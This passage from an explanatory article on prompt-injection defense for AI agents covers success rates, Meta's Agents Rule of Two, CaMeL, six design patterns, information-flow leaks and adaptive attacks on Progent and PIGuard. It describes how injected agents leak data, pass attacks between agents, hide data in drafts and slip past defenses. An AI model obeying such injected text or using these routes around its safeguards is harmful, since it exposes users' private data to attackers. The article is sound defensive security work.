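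Cisco found a similar effect when it sent hostile prompts directly to models, which is closer to jailbreaking than to indirect injection. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single prompts and 24.7% of the time in conversations. The conversations averaged about five prompts across all models, and at a 2.7% success rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed only about 13% of the time. Amazon's Nova Micro showed the opposite effect, resisting attacks better in conversations than on single prompts.

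An attacker can also practice prompt injection in private. Practice doesn't help with guessing an ASLR layout, because each machine has its own, but a commercial model is much the same for every customer. An attacker can pay for access, build a similar agent, test thousands of emails on it and send the victim only the one that worked best. That email may still fail because the victim's agent has different instructions and a different inbox, but the defender won't have seen any of the practice attempts. Practicing on a different model can also help, since Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models.

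### When a low rate is worth having

Lowering an attack's success rate helps most when the attacker has few attempts and can't practice. If an agent's operator blocks a sender after five suspicious emails, and each email has a 30% chance of working, the attacker has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing each email's chance to 1% lowers this to 4.9%. As with ASLR, the benefit depends on someone noticing the failed attempts.

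Lowering an attack's success rate also helps against criminals who send the same attack to many people. If an email goes to 10,000 agents, lowering its success rate from 20% to 2% reduces the expected number of victims from 2,000 to 200. Many of the agents may use the same model, so one email could fool most of them and another almost none, but the average reduction is still the same if the criminals don't adapt.

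Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. At Opus 5's attack success rate of 0.2% per attempt, an agent that meets 50 independent attacks in a year has about a 10% chance of obeying at least one. That may be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but not for one that can empty a company's bank account.

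## Limiting what an injected agent can do

Some developers assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. They put these limits in ordinary software outside the model, so an attacker can't remove them by rewording the injected text.

### Two rules of two

The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, have a rule of this kind for code that handles data from the Internet. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, such code may have at most two of these properties:

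- It handles untrustworthy input, meaning input that has a complicated format or comes from a source Chromium can't verify.
- It is in a memory-unsafe language such as C++.
- It runs with high privilege.

Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019. A developer whose feature has all three properties can rewrite it in a safe language, move it into a sandbox, or accept data only from a source that proves its identity cryptographically. A sandboxed process can also convert a complicated file into a simple one, such as a PNG image into a plain grid of pixels, which privileged code can then read with little risk. Chromium's security team generally rejects new features that break the rule, though some older code still breaks it.

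Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea to AI agents. Within one session, an agent should do at most two of the following:

- A: process untrustworthy input
- B: access sensitive systems or private data
- C: change things or communicate with the outside world

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. Its example is an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email with instructions to collect the user's private messages and forward them back. Removing any one property stops the attack but makes the assistant less useful.

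| Removed | Change to the assistant | Why the attack fails | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only email from trusted senders | The spam never reaches the model | Help with mail from strangers |
| B | It has no access to private data | It has nothing private to send | Replies that draw on earlier mail |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The attacker never receives the message | Automatic replies to strangers |

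Chromium's developers can let highly privileged code process untrustworthy input if they write that code in Rust. An agent's developer has no equivalent option, because attackers can fool every current model, so using a model is always like using an unsafe language. Meta's rule therefore divides privilege into access to private data and the power to act, and the developer has to give up one of those or the untrustworthy input.

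An injected agent can still do harm when it can contact only trusted recipients. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that limiting email to people in the same organization would stop data from leaving it, but an injected agent could still ask a coworker to approve a dangerous action. Meta also acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent false information in the agent's answers.

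### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets an agent read untrusted text, use private data and take actions in one task. It does this by keeping the untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's meeting notes to the address in Ben's latest email. A simplified CaMeL program for this would be:

```python
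email = latest_email(sender="Ben")
address = ask_reader("What address does Ben give?", email)
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
send_email(to=address, body=notes)
```

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the parts of the system, which would handle this request as follows:

1. A planning model writes the program. It sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it finishes before the agent opens any email.
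2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It puts Ben's email in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from, so it knows that the address depends on the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the action against a security policy. The policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

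If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's password resets, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no line that forwards them. The attacker does better by getting the quarantined model to return the attacker's own address. The program then runs as planned, but its last line would send the notes to that address, and only the policy can stop it.

The policy depends on labels that follow the data. If Ben and Julie may read the notes but only Julie may read the budget, then only Julie may read a summary of both. In general, the people who may read a combined value are those who may read every part of it:

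readers(summary) = readers(notes) ∩ readers(budget)

Security researchers call this information-flow control. FIDES, another system for agents, also labels each value as trusted or untrusted and checks those labels before a tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that harm can come from "influence, not content alone". The attacker's address in the example looks like any other address and is dangerous only because the attacker chose it.

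CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks using OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an agent without it. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

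### Six design patterns

CaMeL uses one of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. In all six, untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The table lists what each design forbids and what an attacker can still do.

| Design | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model never sees the results of its actions | Influence the choice from a fixed list, if the attacker writes the request |
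| Plan, then execute | Tool results can't change the list of planned actions | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads a document can't use harmful tools, and may return only a restricted answer such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools can't read untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
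| Code, then execute | Untrusted text can't change the program that the planning model wrote | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The user's words don't stay in the model's input after it has turned them into a request | Influence the request itself |

The restricted answers in map-reduce can make a successful injection almost useless to an attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who controls a file can make the model answer yes, but could get the same result by sending a real invoice.

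An email assistant can't always use such short answers. If the quarantined model drafts a reply, it returns free text and may have to read private messages to write it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could make the model hide private information in the draft using invisible characters. This can happen even when the planning model works as intended, and a user who reads the draft may not notice.

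### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's main property control-flow integrity, after the memory-corruption defense of the same name. An agent has this property if all its tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but can't add a new branch. If the plan is to accept an invitation from a client and decline any other, an attacker might get an invitation accepted, but can't make the agent delete the calendar.

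The attacks that remain closely resemble data-only attacks, which change a program's variables but not its code or jumps. An attacker using prompt injection has less freedom, though, because injected text can corrupt only values that the agent computes from that text, while a memory error may let an attacker overwrite any variable in the program.

The guarantee depends on several trusted parts: the user's request, the planning model, the interpreter, the policy and the labels. If the user pastes text from a malicious website into the request, CaMeL treats the text as trusted and the planning model reads it. Mislabeling untrusted data as trusted causes a similar failure.

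Peters-Gill and colleagues found a further weak point where one agent passes work to another. They set up three agents, each with CaMeL but without any data policies, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. That model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

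The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, much as a safe database library separates a command from the user's text. On a benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with separate channels. An attacker who knows about the gap left by giving each agent its own CaMeL can target it, so the gap matters more than the 0.2% makes it seem.

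### The comparison with memory-safe languages

Like a memory-safe language, CaMeL enforces its rule on every input, including attacks that nobody has thought of. It doesn't rely on a secret or on recognizing an attack. It also has similar weaknesses. Just as a C library can corrupt the Rust program that calls it, an agent that passes on untrusted text as an instruction can undermine another agent's protection. When a user approves an action that the policy would otherwise forbid, the approval works like an `unsafe` block, because the guarantee then depends on a person's judgment.

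A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents the memory error itself, whereas CaMeL only limits what a successful injection can do, since its quarantined model can still follow an attacker's instruction. CaMeL is therefore closest to control-flow integrity, with added rules about where data may go. Nobody has built the equivalent of Rust, which would be a model that never treats data as an instruction.

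CaMeL's version of control-flow integrity is also stricter than the version used for programs. A compiler's policy has to allow every correct run of a program, but CaMeL's planning model writes a new plan for each request, so if the user only wants to send some notes, the plan contains no call that deletes a file or pays a bill.

### Measuring what an injection adds

A user may want an agent to disclose private data, so a ban on all disclosure would be too strict. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never follows untrusted instructions. The comparison is based on research on speculative execution, which compares a processor that runs instructions early with one that runs them in order.

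An attacker can distinguish two possible values of some private data if they can find an input that makes an agent behave visibly differently for the two values. The real agent is relatively secure if it lets an attacker distinguish only those pairs of values that the reference agent also lets them distinguish.

For example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker gains nothing by injecting instructions to send the calendar, because they could have asked for a meeting. But if the injection makes the agent include a password-reset code, the attacker gets something no honest request would reveal.

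The definition can be too permissive. Suppose the reference agent tells a sender whether one guess at a four-digit PIN is correct, and an injection makes the real agent reveal the whole PIN. The definition allows this leak because an attacker could distinguish any two PINs by guessing one of them to the reference agent. Dongol's stricter version rules out the leak by requiring that the reference agent's input not depend on the secret.

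Dongol's main theorem concerns a fence, which takes tools away from an agent. If the fence permanently removes every tool an injection could call, and does so when the agent first reads untrusted text, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The theorem assumes that each injection makes one tool call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It covers the contents and order of the messages an attacker receives, but not their timing.

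An agent that has read untrusted content must lose its ability to communicate before it reads private data. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the web without private data and then lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. Dongol analyzed a similar sequence, in which the agent reads an untrusted email, loses its sending tool and then reads a secret. An injection could still make the agent send any private data that was in its memory from the start, so Meta's switch is safe only if the agent begins with none.

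Dongol also found a leak in an agent with CaMeL-style labels. The agent sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer to a question. Both numbers are public, so the label check allows either. But an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, and the number then reveals one bit of them. If an attacker could repeat this with a different question each time, 20 messages would reveal a six-digit code, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels the choice between branches and is designed to close this leak, but Dongol did not analyze it.

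His results cover only leaks of private data. They don't cover injections that delete a file or pay the wrong person without revealing anything. They also don't cover any agent whose model chooses each action as it goes.

### Tests against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the training, marking and detection methods they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. Researchers have tried far fewer adaptive attacks on defenses outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* describes a small test of Progent, which checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules. Ordinary software does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task.

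The adapted attack targeted this model by describing the malicious action as harmless and already approved. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The table gives averages over three groups of tasks, and attack success is the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

| | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
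| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

In one group, no attack worked even without a defense. Without that group, the attack success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The adapted attack may have done worse because its mild wording also made the agent less likely to follow it. It was also a single template that the researchers wrote by hand, so this test was much weaker than the one by Nasr and colleagues.

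*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger method, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote an attack based on how often the last version had worked. Five defenses had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks sometimes got past every one except Progent. Against PIGuard, a detector, the success rate rose from zero to 28.0%. The attacking model wasn't told which defense it faced and had few tries, so an attacker with that information and more tries might still beat Progent.

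These two tests suggest that rules outside the model are harder to get around than detectors. They don't show how well CaMeL's policies would resist attack, and its developers have demonstrated two side channels that leak data from it.

### What the limits cost

With CaMeL, the agent failed about one in 12 of the tasks it could otherwise complete. With Progent, in the small test, the agent completed two-fifths fewer tasks and made about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A stronger model would probably have written better rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that their multi-agent version of CaMeL only modestly reduced the number of tasks the strongest models completed.

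An average also doesn't show which tasks the agent can no longer do. A planning model can't write a complete plan if the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, or to follow a website's instructions for registering for a conference. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a study of automated attacks, argues that planning everything in advance gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content, as in these examples, so the requests that are hardest to plan for are also the most dangerous to handle without a plan.

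Someone also has to write the policies. A rule that allows email only to coworkers is easy to write but blocks every reply to a customer. A rule that allows replies to anyone who has written first lets an attacker receive replies by emailing first. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible ones. Progent has a model write the rules instead, but an attacker can then try to influence that model.

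Developers often handle exceptions by having the agent ask the user for approval. If an agent asks 40 times each working day and one request in 10,000 is an attack, the user will see about one attack a year among thousands of harmless requests. Meta and Beurer-Kellner et al. both warn that people may approve such a request without checking it properly. Requests are even harder to check when the agent reads them aloud.

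How specific the user's approval is also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but the system records only that the agent may send one email. The injected agent uses that permission to send her private data, and the system then blocks her real reply. If the approval covers the exact text and recipient, the agent can send only what she approved. An attacker who supplied a false account number can still succeed if Alice approves the message without noticing it.
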